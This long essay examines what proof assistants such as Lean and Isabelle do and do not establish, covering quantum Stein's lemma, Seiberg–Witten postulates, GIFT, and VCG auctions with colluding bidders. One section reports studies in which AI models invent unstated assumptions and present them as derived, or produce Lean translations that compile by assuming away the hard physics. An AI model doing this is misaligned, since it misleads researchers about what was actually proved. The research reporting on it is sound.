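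People found the fault in another Physlib result, the generalized quantum Stein's lemma, before anyone used a proof assistant. In the lemma, an experimenter receives *n* quantum systems and has to decide whether they are *n* copies of a state ρ or are in some other state from a given set, such as the set of states without entanglement. For a fixed probability of rejecting ρ when it is correct, the lemma gives the rate at which the probability of accepting ρ when it is wrong shrinks as *n* grows. If the rate is 0.1, the probability of wrongly accepting ρ is roughly *e*⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 22,000, for 100 systems.

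Physicists published a proof of the generalized quantum Stein's lemma in 2010, and in 2023 others found a gap in it. Hayashi and Yamasaki then proved the lemma in *Generalized Quantum Stein's Lemma and Second Law of Quantum Resource Theories* (2024). The lemma was therefore true even though its original proof had failed, whereas the Higgs theorem was false.

Meiburg, Lessa and Soldati (2025), in *A Formalization of the Generalized Quantum Stein's Lemma in Lean*, translated the new proof and found only minor imprecisions. The proof uses relative entropy, which measures how well a test can distinguish one state from another and can be infinite. At one step Hayashi and Yamasaki subtracted two relative entropies and cancelled terms, which can fail because ∞ − ∞ has no agreed value. Meiburg and colleagues fixed the step by using only sums. Another step started from an arbitrary sequence of states,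 but the argument works only if a certain quantity is finite for that sequence, and a suitable sequence was easy to find.

Lean exposed the faulty subtraction only because Meiburg and colleagues had defined relative entropy carefully. They could have set every infinite relative entropy to 0, following the convention that makes division by zero equal zero. Lean would then have accepted the subtraction, but the lemma would have been about a different quantity. A relative entropy of 0 normally means that two states are identical, while an infinite one means that they differ in an especially detectable way.

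In October 2025 the formal proof still relied on a few standard facts that Meiburg and colleagues had not yet proved in Lean. One was the data processing inequality, which implies that processing two states cannot make them easier to distinguish. Lean accepts such a statement provisionally if the user writes `sorry` in place of a proof, so it had certified only that the lemma follows from these facts. Meiburg and colleagues expected to prove them within a few months. In July 2026 *Lean-Quantum* (2026), a project that their work inspired, described that work as one that "aims to formalize" the proof. The remaining risk is probably small, since physicists have long had proofs of these facts on paper.

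### How many papers contain such errors?

Tooby-Smith believes that the Higgs error is the first non-trivial one that formalization has found in a research-level physics paper. The paper was also one of the first that anyone had tried to formalize, and Tooby-Smith chose it partly because an error seemed unlikely. Tooby-Smith therefore makes the "worrying extrapolation" that the physics literature contains many such errors.

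The sample is too small to say how many papers contain such an error. If one error had turned up in three papers drawn at random, a 95% confidence interval for the share of papers with one would run from about 1% to 91%. But the papers were not drawn at random. The 2006 paper had far more readers than most, and they missed the error for twenty years, so less-read papers may well be worse. On the other hand, the 2006 paper claimed to settle the stability of every possible potential, so a single exception was enough to refute it. Many physics papers make narrower claims, such as a calculation for typical parameter values, which a rare boundary case would not affect. A formalization that finds an error is also more likely to be written up than one that finds none.

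The gap in the 2010 proof of Stein's lemma went unnoticed for thirteen years, which gives the extrapolation some support. Many physics papers therefore seem likely to contain mistakes that formalization would expose. But neither case shows that many of these mistakes would change what physicists believe about the world. Stein's lemma now has a new proof, and the Higgs error concerned potentials that physicists seldom use.

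## The Seiberg–Witten solution: a physics argument rebuilt on named postulates

The papers on the Higgs potential and Stein's lemma contained proofs, which people could translate into Lean. Most results in theoretical physics have no such proof. Physicists trust them because several lines of reasoning lead to the same answer and, where possible, because experiments agree. In July 2026 Douglas, a physicist at Harvard, formalized the argument for one such result, which Nathan Seiberg and Edward Witten published in 1994. Douglas turned the argument's physical premises into eight named postulates and had Lean check what follows from them. Most of the problems were in the postulates, several of which were at first vacuous or false.

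### What Seiberg and Witten found

Yang–Mills theories describe forces such as the strong force, which binds quarks into protons. Physicists can usually calculate by hand with such a theory only where the force is weak. Seiberg and Witten studied a version called *N* = 2 SU(2) super-Yang–Mills, which has a great deal of supersymmetry, a symmetry between matter particles and force-carrying particles. This let them find the theory's low-energy behaviour exactly, however strong the force. The theory is a model and does not describe the actual strong force, so the premises of their argument need to be true only of the model.

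The theory has many possible vacuums, one for each value of a complex number *u*. In almost all of them, the low-energy physics resembles electromagnetism, with particles that can carry an electric charge *n*ₑ, a magnetic charge *n*ₘ, or both. Three functions of *u* describe this low-energy theory. One is the coupling τ, whose imaginary part is larger when the force is weaker. The other two, *a* and *a*_D, set a lower bound of |*n*ₑ*a* + *n*ₘ*a*_D| on the mass of a particle with charges *n*ₑ and *n*ₘ. The particles that matter most here have exactly this mass.

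Seiberg and Witten read all three functions off the curve

*y*² = (*x*² − *u*)² − Λ⁴

where Λ is the energy scale of the theory. With complex *x* and *y*, the solutions form the surface of a doughnut, and τ is a ratio of two integrals, one for each way around it. The right-hand side is zero when *x*² = *u* + Λ² or *x*² = *u* − Λ², which normally gives four roots. Two of them merge when *u* is Λ² or −Λ², and the doughnut pinches. A magnetic monopole becomes massless at Λ², and a particle with both kinds of charge, called a dyon, at −Λ².

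Nikita Nekrasov later reached the same answer by a different calculation, and mathematicians have proved that the two agree. They have not proved that either describes the quantum theory, because that would require a rigorous definition of the theory. Douglas compares the difficulty to that of a Millennium Prize problem. *Formalization of QFT* (Douglas, Hoback and colleagues, 2026) describes that problem as constructing quantum Yang–Mills theory in four dimensions and proving that its lightest excitation has a positive mass. The paper's Lean project constructed only a free theory, in which particles do not interact.

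### Eight postulates, a dictionary and five theorems

Without a definition of the theory, Douglas had to start from what physicists believe about it. For SU(2), the postulates are as follows.

| Postulate | Content |
|---|---|
| H0, ingredients | The low-energy theory has functions *a*, *a*_D and τ, and particles with whole-number electric and magnetic charges. |
| H1, special geometry | One function *F*(*a*), the prepotential, determines the rest: *a*_D is its first derivative and τ its second. The imaginary part of τ is positive. |
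| H2, massless particles | The low-energy description fails exactly where a charged particle becomes massless. |
| H3, going around | Following the theory once around such a point changes the charges by a rule that depends on the massless particle's charge. |
| H4, duality | Descriptions that differ only in which charges count as electric are equivalent. |
| H5, symmetry | The set of vacuums has a symmetry, which exchanges *u* and −*u*. |
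| H6, weak force | *F* is the sum of two known terms and a series of corrections in powers of Λ⁴, which come from quantum effects called instantons. |
| H7, change of scale | Multiplying Λ and *a* by *t* multiplies *F* by *t*². Multiplying Λ by *i* only adds ½*ba*² to *F*, where *b* is an integer. |

All eight are hypotheses or definitions, and none is a Lean axiom. The formal statements use mathematical names, such as `periodCombination` for *n*ₑ*a* + *n*ₘ*a*_D, and a dictionary gives the physical meaning of each name. Douglas forbids physical vocabulary in the axioms so that they can't include an unnoticed claim about physics.

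The SU(2) results use five axioms beyond Lean's own logic, each a classical textbook theorem missing from Mathlib. Two concern a function λ that appears in the uniqueness argument, two are identities about the series that define it, and the fifth is Jacobi's inversion theorem, which Douglas uses to construct τ. Douglas chose to leave them unproved because proving them would be library work. Such axioms can be removed later. The first release of the free-field project assumed three mathematical results, and Douglas and colleagues report that they and other Lean users have since proved or avoided all three.

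Physical postulates are harder to remove, although Douglas thinks some could become theorems. Supersymmetry gives a matrix whose eigenvalues are *M* + |*Z*| and *M* − |*Z*|, where *M* is a particle's mass and *Z* = *n*ₑ*a* + *n*ₘ*a*_D. The eigenvalues cannot be negative, so *M* is at least |*Z*|. This bound is the core of H2, and deriving it takes only linear algebra. A proof in Lean would replace part of H2 with a more basic assumption about supersymmetry.

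### Why there is only one answer

Douglas's main theorem for SU(2) is that a coupling τ with the required properties exists and is unique, apart from the choice of which charges to call electric. The proof of uniqueness relies on the function λ, which takes a complex number τ with positive imaginary part to a complex number other than 0 and 1. Two numbers τ and τ′ have the same λ exactly when

τ′ = (*p*τ + *q*)/(*r*τ + *s*)

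for some integers with *ps* − *qr* = 1, where *p* and *s* are odd and *q* and *r* are even. Physically, each such change relabels the electric and magnetic charges.

Now take any coupling τ(*u*) that satisfies the premises, and let *J*(*u*) = λ(τ(*u*)). Going around a special point changes τ only by a relabelling, so *J* comes back to the same value. The premises also determine how *J* behaves at the special points. It tends to 0 as *u* goes to infinity, to 1 as *u* approaches Λ², and to infinity as *u* approaches −Λ². Everywhere else it is finite and different from 0 and 1. A function that is infinite only at −Λ² and zero only at infinity must have the form *C*/(*u* + Λ²)ᵏ, with *k* a positive whole number. This equals 1 at *k* different values of *u*, and the only permitted one is Λ², so *k* = 1 and *C* = 2Λ²:

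λ(τ(*u*)) = 2Λ²/(*u* + Λ²)

Two couplings that satisfy the premises therefore have the same λ at every *u*. Near any point they differ by a single relabelling, and a standard theorem about complex functions extends that relabelling to the whole region. At *u* = 3Λ², for example, the formula gives λ = ½, which is the value of λ at τ = *i*. Another physicist might find τ = *i* + 2 there, which describes the same physics.

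Douglas also checked that the proof needs the condition on the value 1. The function 4Λ⁴/(*u* + Λ²)² meets all the other conditions, but it equals 1 at both *u* = Λ² and *u* = −3Λ², which would make the ordinary vacuum at −3Λ² special.

Seiberg and Witten assumed that only two finite values of *u* are special. Douglas derived this number from the postulates, for curves of a certain algebraic form. The behaviour around the special points allows their number to be 2, 14, 26 and so on, and Douglas found an explicit curve with 14. H7 excludes every number except 2. Formalization therefore removed a premise from the original argument and identified H7 as the postulate that replaces it.

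### Larger groups

Physicists have extended the solution to theories based on SU(*N*), where the surface has *N* − 1 holes. Douglas's code includes existence and uniqueness theorems for these theories too, but the theorems depend on an axiom called `periodRigidityAxiom`. One clause of the axiom is that any two descriptions that satisfy the postulates and have a connected overlap differ only by a relabelling of charges. The uniqueness theorem repeats this clause, with the same hypotheses and conclusion.

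Douglas is open about this, calling the SU(*N*) part an "axiomatized skeleton" and leaving the proof to future work. Lean's list of axioms for the theorem also includes `periodRigidityAxiom`, but only the axiom's definition, not its name, shows that it contains the theorem.

### What went wrong with the postulates

Lean accepted every faulty postulate described below.

Douglas first treated *a*, *a*_D and τ as ordinary functions, with one value for each *u*. External reviewers pointed out that this leaves only a free theory, in which particles do not interact. Since the imaginary part of τ is positive, (τ − *i*)/(τ + *i*) has absolute value less than 1. A complex function that stays bounded near isolated points extends smoothly across them, and one that is bounded on the whole plane is constant. So this fraction, and therefore τ, would be the same in every vacuum. The revised version allows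 τ to change when *u* circles a special point, as it does in the Seiberg–Witten solution.

H3 was true by construction. It stated that some transformation of the charges equals the one the rule prescribes, and the rule itself defines such a transformation. The new version requires that following the theory around the point produce this transformation. H2 and H5 needed similar repairs. H2 must require a nonzero charge, because a particle with no charge satisfies the mass formula with a mass of zero. H5 must require a symmetry that moves at least one vacuum, because leaving every vacuum where it is also counts as a symmetry.

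Douglas then made H5 more precise, but the new version was false. It required a symmetry of order exactly 2*N*, meaning that it must be applied 2*N* times to get back to the start, or four times for SU(2). The symmetry has order four when it acts on the underlying field φ, which it multiplies by *i*. But *u* is proportional to φ², so the symmetry takes *u* to −*u*, and applying it twice restores *u*. Textbooks say the symmetry acts on the vacuums without mentioning this difference. H5 now requires only that the order divide 2*N*.

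H6 fitted any prepotential at all. It stated that *F* has the form

*F* = *F*₀ + *F*₁ + *c*₁(*a*)Λ⁴ + *c*₂(*a*)Λ⁸ + …

where *F*₀ and *F*₁ are the known terms. But for any *F* one can set *c*₁ = (*F* − *F*₀ − *F*₁)/Λ⁴ and make the other coefficients zero. In physics the coefficients do not depend on Λ, which rules this out, but a statement about a single value of Λ cannot express that. Douglas instead required that *c*ₖ(*ta*) = *t*²⁻⁴ᵏ*c*ₖ(*a*), which follows from the way the theory scales. This makes *c*₁ a constant divided by *a*², so only the constant is left to choose.

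As printed, however, the repaired H6 seems to have the opposite fault, because it also requires every coefficient to be differentiable at every *a*, including *a* = 0. A constant divided by *a*² is infinite there unless the constant is zero, and the same goes for the later coefficients. The printed H6 therefore permits no instanton corrections, although the Seiberg–Witten solution has them. The SU(2) uniqueness theorem still holds, because it uses only the behaviour of τ at large *u*. Douglas lists the SU(2) prepotential as still to be constructed in Lean, and trying to prove that it satisfies H6 would presumably expose the problem.

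Douglas found the earlier fault in H6 by using the test for vacuous premises, which is to ask "what stops the witness from being reverse-engineered from the thing being constrained". Here the witness, the thing said to exist, is the set of coefficients. H7 also has a witness, the integer *b*, but the same *b* must work for every Λ and *a*, so it cannot be adjusted to hide a mismatch. The test does not catch premises that are too strong, as the printed H6 seems to be. To catch those, a reviewer needs an example that satisfies the premise.

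The code contains such an example for a related theory, the SU(2) theory with matter particles added. In that theory, two special points can collide at an Argyres–Douglas point, where the curve has a triple root. With one kind of matter particle and a suitable mass, the right-hand side of the curve becomes (*x* + ½Λ)³(*x* − ³⁄₂Λ), as anyone can check by multiplying out. Lean also proves that the original SU(2) curve never has a triple root, so the definition of such points gives the right answer in both cases. But the example's functions *a*, *a*_D and τ satisfy the conditions Douglas had set, even though they are not those of the real theory. Douglas concludes that the conditions are still too weak.

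### Checking premises by computer and by review

Douglas tested the statements with numerical content using separate programs that share no code with the Lean development. The nine suites contain 278 checks, run at a precision of 30 to 40 digits. One suite settled the formula for *J*, for which different conventions in the literature lead to six candidates. The program integrated around the doughnut and compared the result with each candidate, and only 2Λ²/(*u* + Λ²) matched. The checks twice revealed an error in the checking program itself, such as a root taken on the wrong branch.

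A proposed set of axioms about elliptic integrals, the integrals that give *a* and *a*_D, shows the limits of such tests. It passed 62 checks at 40 digits, and an AI reviewer instructed to look for faults still rejected it, for three reasons:

- For each *u* there was a suitable τ, but the axioms did not guarantee that one could choose the values so that τ varies smoothly with *u*.
- They did not specify the limits at the edges of the region.
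- They described the transformations that come from going around the special points, but not which transformation belongs to which point.

The axioms were true but too weak to derive the theorems Douglas wanted, so no numerical test could have found these gaps. Douglas corrected the axioms and had them reviewed again before adopting them.

Another error did not break the proofs. Douglas uses a matrix of integers to describe what happens to the charges around a special point. The matrix should leave one kind of charge unchanged, up to sign, but for a while the code contained one that leaves none unchanged. That matrix had every property the proofs used, including the right determinant, so Lean still accepted the theorems although the physics was wrong. To fix this, Douglas proved in Lean that the matrix is of the right type, even though no other theorem needs this.

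These checks can show that a postulate matches what physicists mean by it. The reason to believe the postulates is instead that perturbation theory, Nekrasov's instanton calculation and the curve all give the same prepotential. Douglas cites this agreement as evidence but does not include it in the Lean code.

### What the printed list leaves out

Douglas presents formalization as a way to reduce what readers must trust to a short list that Lean can print. For the SU(2) uniqueness theorem, `#print axioms` lists five items: Lean's three logical axioms and the two facts about λ. *seiberg-witten*, the project's page in Lean's package registry, Reservoir, reports that the comparator tool confirmed the list in July 2026. Douglas's introduction says the command will reveal "precisely which physical inputs" a result uses, but the list contains no physics, because all the physics is in hypotheses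 and definitions.

The uniqueness theorem assumes `SameSWMonodromy`, whose definition already contains the formula λ(τ(*u*)) = 2Λ²/(*u* + Λ²). Another theorem derives the formula from the behaviour of *J* at the special points. That behaviour follows from conditions that Douglas describes as "shadows" of H1 to H4 and H6, restated for the SU(2) case. Lean checks each derivation, but a person has to judge whether the restated conditions mean the same as the postulates. The count of special points also relies on translating massless particles into properties of polynomials, which Douglas justifies by citing a classical table by the mathematician Kunihiko Kodaira.

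*Axiom-Audited Trustworthy Formalization of Game-Theoretic Commitment in Lean* separates the question of which axioms a proof uses from the question of where an unproved outside assumption enters. Its code automatically checks the axiom list of each of its 56 declarations and flags any change. A similar test covers Douglas's lists, but it would not detect the change if someone weakened H6.

Even so, the reviewer has less to check, because the postulates take up a page or two of Lean and nobody has to check the calculations with elliptic integrals. But someone who knows both Lean and supersymmetric field theory still has to read every line and judge whether each premise is too weak or too strong. Even Douglas, one of the two physicists Argyres–Douglas points are named after, needed several attempts.

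### GIFT: many theorems and no physics

An even shorter axiom list can accompany a much weaker argument. De La Fournière (2026), in *Geometric Information Field Theory*, proposes to derive the constants of particle physics from the geometry of a seven-dimensional space called K₇. The project, GIFT for short, has its own Lean code. GIFT's *Formal Verification in Theoretical Physics* reports more than 290 verified relations and "zero domain-specific axioms". One of the relations concerns the Weinberg angle, which measures how electromagnetism and the weak force mix:

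```lean
theorem weinberg_angle_certified :
  (b2_K7 : ℚ) / (b3_K7 + dim_G2) = 3 / 13
```

The code defines the three names as 21, 77 and 14, so the theorem is that 21/91 = 3/13. The arithmetic is correct, but only the theorem's name connects the fraction to any force.

The fraction 3/13 is about 0.2308, close to the measured value of 0.2312 given in GIFT's *Geometric Information Field Theory*. This agreement is evidence for the theory if the geometry of K₇ requires the formula 21/(77 + 14), but not if someone tried combinations of numbers until one came close. The Lean proof is the same in both cases, so it cannot be used to tell them apart.

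GIFT acknowledges much of this, listing the physical interpretation and whether other geometries would work equally well among the things it has not proved. It also reports that formalization caught several sign errors and wrong cancellations. The claim of zero axioms is less clear, because GIFT's *Lean Formalization* counts seven, including topological inputs and the existence of a suitable geometry on K₇, and the package page *GIFT mathematical core* counts 15 for a later version. Even a true count of zero would not help, because the count excludes definitions such as `b2_K7 = 21`. The planned neutrino experiment DUNE will be a better test, since it will measure an angle that the theory predicts to be 197 degrees.

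The same problem can arise with a more ambitious theorem. In *New Member*, Washburn (2025) announced a 9,250-line Lean proof of the Yang–Mills Millennium problem, free of axioms and gaps and based on Washburn's own framework, Recognition Science. The final theorem states that some object satisfies the condition `is_pure_su3_ym`. The theorem's value depends on whether that condition describes Yang–Mills theory, and a proof can be free of axioms even if it does not.

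### Do AI systems invent assumptions?

Douglas wants explicit premises because AI systems now produce physics derivations. Software can catch wrong algebra, so Douglas thinks the characteristic error of these systems is making up an assumption and presenting it as derived.

*The AI Research Assistant* (2026) describes an error of this kind. An AI system was looking for a bound that involved the second derivative of a function. It assumed that this derivative never changes sign, then treated it as constant and reached a seemingly perfect bound. But a function that never changes sign need not be constant, as 1 + *x*² shows. The researcher found the mistake only by checking the argument in detail. In Lean, the step would have failed unless someone had added a hypothesis that the derivative is constant, which a reader could see.

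Larger tests give a more mixed picture. In *PHYRD*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave five AI models problems in theoretical physics, some of which changed a condition in a published paper and asked what follows. In 209 pairs of answers to these modified problems, the models made 123 calculation errors without tools and 67 with tools such as computer algebra, while the number of conceptual errors stayed about the same. This effect of tools fits Douglas's argument better than a simple count of errors would. The main type of error also varied by model. On the problems that asked for derivations of published results, most of GPT-5.6 Sol's errors were incomplete or unsupported arguments, while most of GLM-5.2's were miscalculations.

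*LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports few conceptual errors among the strongest models. Of the 39 models tested on 75 problems in quantum field theory, twelve scored above 95%. When strong models failed, they miscalculated, answered a different question, or substituted a familiar textbook result for the one the problem required. That substitution is close to inventing an assumption, since the textbook result holds under different conditions. The test probably understates this risk. Research papers seldom state all their assumptions and conventions, but Liu and colleagues rewrote problems that lacked them, so the models had little occasion to make up their own.

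Asking an AI system to list its open assumptions is a poor substitute for formalization. In *Articulating Assumptions in AI-Generated Scientific Analyses through Task Decomposition* (2026), a model was asked ten times, for each of seven physics analyses, to name up to three unsettled choices. Of its 208 answers, 47 concerned choices that were open. Another 143 concerned choices that the instructions had already settled, so a reviewer would have spent most of their time on those.

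AI can introduce assumptions when it formalizes an argument. In *FormalScience*, Meadows, Zhang and Freitas (2026) used AI models, supervised by one physicist, to translate 200 university physics problems and their solutions into Lean. All 200 translations compile, but about a quarter replace the physical calculation with an abstract argument, often a trivial one. One problem asks for the energy of an electric charge, which the student should find by integrating the force along a path from infinity. The Lean version takes the potential as given, so the proof only has to show that *x* − 0 = *x*. More than three quarters of the quantum-mechanics proofs replace physical objects with simpler ones, for instance by representing the state of a system as a single complex number.

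This is partly because Lean's library lacked vector calculus and the notation of quantum mechanics, and newer models may do better. Meadows and colleagues also found a benefit. In about a quarter of the problems, the translation states premises that the original solution left out, such as that a denominator is not zero. But a system that must produce code that compiles can always assume the difficult step. Lean rejects a derivation that relies on an invented assumption, but accepts it if the assumption is stated as a hypothesis, so only someone who reads the statement will notice that the step was never proved.

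## Auctions: proved properties, verified software and real bidders

Unlike gas molecules, bidders can exploit a theory about their behaviour. Auction theory makes assumptions about what people want and whether they act alone, but people who see a possible bargain have reason to look for ways around the rules. In other respects auctions suit a proof assistant well, because their rules are exact and a computer often carries them out. *ForMaRE* (Kerber, Lange and Rowat, 2013) describes a University of Birmingham project of the same name, short for "formal mathematical reasoning in economics". The project aimed to build a toolbox of checked definitions and theorems that auction designers could use to verify their own designs. Almost everyone who had formalized economics until then was a computer scientist, but ForMaRE included an economist, Colin Rowat. Its work on auctions began with an undisputed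 theorem.

### Why honest bidding is never worse

In 1961 the economist William Vickrey analysed an auction in which each person submits one sealed bid. The highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. He proved that no bidder can do better than to bid what the good is worth to them.

Suppose a painting is worth 10 to you, and let *h* be the highest bid from anyone else. If you win, you pay *h*, whatever you bid.

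- If *h* is below 10, an honest bid of 10 wins and earns you 10 − *h*. Any other winning bid earns the same, and a losing bid earns nothing.
- If *h* is above 10, an honest bid loses and earns nothing. To win you would have to pay more than 10 for something worth 10.
- If *h* is exactly 10, you earn nothing whether you win or lose.

Honest bidding is therefore at least as good as any other bid, whatever the others do. Economists call this a weakly dominant strategy. If everyone bids honestly, the painting goes to the person who values it most, so the auction is efficient. In an ordinary sealed-bid auction, where winners pay their own bids, bidding your full value of 10 could never earn you anything, so you would have to guess how far below 10 to bid.

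### Where the premises are

For the formal version, Lange, Caminati and colleagues (2013), in *A Qualitative Comparison of the Suitability of Four Theorem Provers*, write a bidder's payoff as

*u* = *vx* − *p*

where *v* is the value of the good to the bidder, *x* is 1 for the winner and 0 for everyone else, and *p* is the price the bidder pays. The theorem is that a bid of *v* gives at least as high a *u* as any other bid, whatever the others bid.

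The letter *v* stands for one number that does not change with anyone else's bid, an assumption called private values. This assumption suits a painting that you want for your own wall, but it suits a radio licence less well. Milgrom (2004), who helped to design the American spectrum auctions, points out in *Putting Auction Theory to Work* that firms have different information about technology and future demand, so they may need to pool what they know even to estimate their own profits. A firm that wins a licence learns that its rivals thought the licence was worth less, which may be a reason to regret the bid.

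The second premise is the formula itself, under which a bidder cares only about value minus price. It doesn't describe a firm that wants its rival to pay more, or one that will receive a share of its rival's profit.

The premise that bidders do not collude is harder to find because it isn't among the theorem's hypotheses. The theorem compares two bids by one bidder while everyone else's bids stay the same. It is therefore true even of colluders, but it doesn't cover two bidders changing their bids together.

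The formal proof makes the theorem's statement more precise, though it adds little to anyone's confidence in the theorem. Lange and colleagues started from a version by the economist Eric Maskin, who stated the theorem in two sentences and proved it in six. They needed nine definitions before they could begin, and their first elaboration of Maskin's proof had nine cases, which they later rearranged into four. They also had to decide what happens with only one bidder, when there is no second-highest bid. The standard literature largely overlooks this case. They could either require at least two bidders or define the highest of no bids as 0, which would give a lone bidder the good for free. They had to decide how to handle ties too, because two equal highest bids do not determine a winner.

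### The same theorem in four systems

Lange and colleagues formalized the theorem in four systems to see which would suit auction designers. Isabelle and Mizar check proofs that a person writes, although Isabelle can also find small steps by itself. In the other two, automated provers search for the proof, but a person chooses which facts they may use and supplies intermediate lemmas.

| System | State of the proof in 2013 | Checking time | Size relative to the written proof |
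|---|---|---|---|
| Isabelle | complete | a few seconds | 1.3 |
| Mizar | complete | a few seconds | 1.7 |
| CASL, with several automated provers | complete | about an hour | 1.5 |
| Theorema 2.0 | statements only | – | – |

Auction designers found Theorema's notation the easiest to read because it resembles that of a textbook, but its new version still lacked some of the inference rules the proof needed. No system met all the requirements, and ForMaRE continued with Isabelle, which has a large user community and can turn definitions into programs. A first-time user wrote the initial Isabelle proof and an expert then rewrote most of it, so an economist working alone would probably have struggled.

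The comparison predates most work in Lean and is a poor guide to choosing a system today, but two of its lessons still apply. First, a system should be able to search for examples and counterexamples, as Isabelle and the CASL tools could, since this can reveal contradictory hypotheses. Second, sharing variables between statements can hide mistakes. In CASL, someone who pastes a formula into the wrong statement may change its meaning without getting an error message, because the variable already has a meaning there.

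*An Introduction to Mechanized Reasoning* (Kerber, Lange and Rowat, 2018) describes other researchers who used a model checker, a program that tries every case, instead of writing a proof in a proof assistant. There are infinitely many possible bids, so the researchers recorded only whether a bid was above, equal to or below the bidder's value. After somebody proved by hand that this simplification would not affect the result, the program confirmed in a quarter of a second that honest bidding is best, for any number of bidders.

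### Selling several goods at once

Governments often sell many radio licences together, and a firm may want two neighbouring licences much more than either alone. The combinatorial Vickrey auction, or VCG after Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves, lets everyone bid on any combination of goods. The auctioneer chooses the allocation with the highest total of bids. Each bidder then pays

price = (highest total the others could reach if this bidder were absent) − (total of the others' bids in the chosen allocation)

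In other words, bidders pay what their presence costs everyone else. With a single good, the winner pays the second-highest bid, as before.

Suppose bidder 1 offers 10 for goods A and B together, bidder 2 offers 6 for A, and bidder 3 offers 6 for B. Bidders 2 and 3 win because their bids total 12, which is more than 10. Without bidder 2, the highest total would be bidder 1's 10. In the chosen allocation, the only other winning bid is bidder 3's 6, so bidder 2 pays 10 − 6 = 4. By the same calculation, bidder 3 pays 4, and the seller receives 8.

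### From definition to program

Caminati, Kerber and colleagues (2013), in *Proving soundness of combinatorial Vickrey auctions and generating verified executable code*, defined this auction in Isabelle in order to produce software from the definition. They needed two versions of each concept. The first resembles a textbook definition. For example, it defines a possible allocation as any way of giving separate bundles of goods to different bidders. An auction designer can easily review this version, but a computer cannot run it because it contains no method for finding the allocations. The second is an algorithm that lists the allocations one by one. The group had to prove in Isabelle that both versions give the same allocations. Isabelle then translates the algorithm into Scala, a language widely used in business software.

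The proof for several goods was unfinished in 2013. Two years later the group published the formalization in Isabelle's public archive. There Caminati, Kerber and colleagues (2015), in *VCG*, report the following properties, both for the definition and for the Scala code:

- The allocation and the prices are well defined, including when there are ties.
- Only participants receive goods, and they receive only goods that are in the auction.
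- The auction never allocates a good twice.
- No price is negative.

Some of these properties were easy to prove. In Isabelle, anything defined as a function has exactly one output for each input, and the definition of an allocation already rules out selling a good twice.

To rely on the program, a seller has to trust Isabelle, its code generator and the unverified software that connects the program to the outside world. For example, the generated code represents prices as fractions, while a bidder types in a decimal, so a programmer has to write the conversion. If the conversion turned 10.50 into 1,050, the verified code would run the auction with the wrong bid. The program was also a demonstration and not ready for a large sale, because the 2013 algorithm lists every way to divide the goods among the bidders, and ten bidders can divide ten goods in ten billion ways.

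The listed properties are weak enough that a program that gave everything to the first bidder for free would have all of them. The proof that the code follows the VCG rule rules out such a program, so a designer has to read the definition of the rule as well as the list of theorems about it.

An economist would also want proofs that honest bidding is best, that the goods go to the people who value them most, that the seller earns some particular amount, and that a group of bidders cannot profit by cooperating, but the list includes none of these. The formal model starts from the bids and omits the bidders' values, so the first two claims cannot be stated in it without an addition.

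### Two bidders who cooperate

Jouvelot and Gallego Arias (2022) later supplied the missing proof in *A Foundational Framework for the Specification and Verification of Mechanism Design*, using Rocq (then called Coq) to prove that honest bidding is a dominant strategy in the VCG auction. But their theorem, like Vickrey's, concerns one bidder at a time.

Now suppose that bidders 2 and 3 agree to bid 10 each, although the goods are still worth only 6 to them. Their bids total 20, so they win again. Without bidder 2, the best total would be 10. Bidder 3's bid is also 10, so bidder 2 pays 10 − 10 = 0. By the same calculation, bidder 3 also pays 0.

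| Bid 1 (A and B) | Bid 2 (A) | Bid 3 (B) | Bidder 2 pays | Bidder 3 pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The middle row shows why this does not contradict the theorem about honest bidding. If only bidder 2 raises their bid, bidder 2 gains nothing but bidder 3 pays four units less. When both raise their bids, both profit, because each lowers the other's price. Neither has a reason to break the agreement, since a bidder cannot reduce their own price by lowering their bid.

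Every property proved for the code still holds. The code produces one outcome, gives no good to two people, and charges a price of 0, which is not negative. Only the premise that bidders do not collude has failed, and the seller has lost all 8 units of revenue as a result. In this example the goods still go to the people who value them most. But if they were worth only 3 each to bidders 2 and 3, honest bids would total 6 and lose to bidder 1's bid of 10. By bidding 10 each, the two would still win and pay nothing, even though the goods are worth 10 to bidder 1 and only 6 to them combined.

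Better software could not have detected this from the bids, because three honest bidders might have submitted the same ones. Caminati and colleagues give a similar example, in which bidder 1 offers 2 for the pair, the others offer 2 for single goods, and the winners pay nothing although nobody has colluded. The honest and dishonest cases differ only in how much the bidders value the goods, and the program never receives those values. One firm could also use the trick alone by registering under two names, so the seller also has to know who the bidders are.

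### New Zealand's spectrum sales

New Zealand's government first sold rights to radio frequencies in 1990. On the advice of the consulting firm NERA, it held a separate sealed-bid auction for each licence, in which the highest bidder won and paid the second-highest bid. Milgrom quotes a 1994 account by the economist John McMillan, in which one firm bid NZ$100,000 and paid NZ$6, and another bid NZ$7 million and paid NZ$5,000. Consultants had projected revenue of NZ$250 million, but the sales raised NZ$36 million.

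McMillan's second case is probably one of the sales in the official results. Radio Spectrum Management's *Radio Frequency Tender 2* lists three nationwide bands for mobile phones. BellSouth paid NZ$25.2 million for one, and the telephone company Telecom paid NZ$11.2 million for another and NZ$5,000 for the third. The NZ$5,000 sale did not stand, and after court action the band went back on sale in 1993. Radio Spectrum Management's *Tender 5 Results* shows that Telecom Australia bought nearly the same frequencies for NZ$13 million.

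The low prices did not contradict Vickrey's theorem. If one firm bids 7 million and the next bids 5,000, the rule sets the price at 5,000. The theorem concerns honest bidding and efficient allocation, and does not guarantee the seller any particular revenue. The government also wanted revenue, or at least to avoid headlines about firms paying a tiny fraction of their bids, and the theorem did not address those goals. A substantial reserve price, below which the seller keeps the licence, would have limited the damage, but the sale at NZ$6 suggests that there was none. Collusion could also have produced such prices, but a shortage of serious bidders is enough to explain them.

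A premise failed in the sale of seven nearly identical television licences. Milgrom argues that a separate second-price auction for each licence works well only if the value of one licence does not depend on which others the bidder wins. Suppose a broadcaster needs just one licence, worth 400 to it, and two are on sale. If the highest rival bid is 100 for each and the broadcaster bids 400 on both, it wins both, pays 200 and makes a profit of 200. It would have made 300 by bidding on only one. But if rivals bid 500 for the first licence and 100 for the second, it gets nothing by bidding 400 on only the first and makes 300 by bidding 400 on both. No way of bidding is best whatever the others do, so the broadcaster has to guess.

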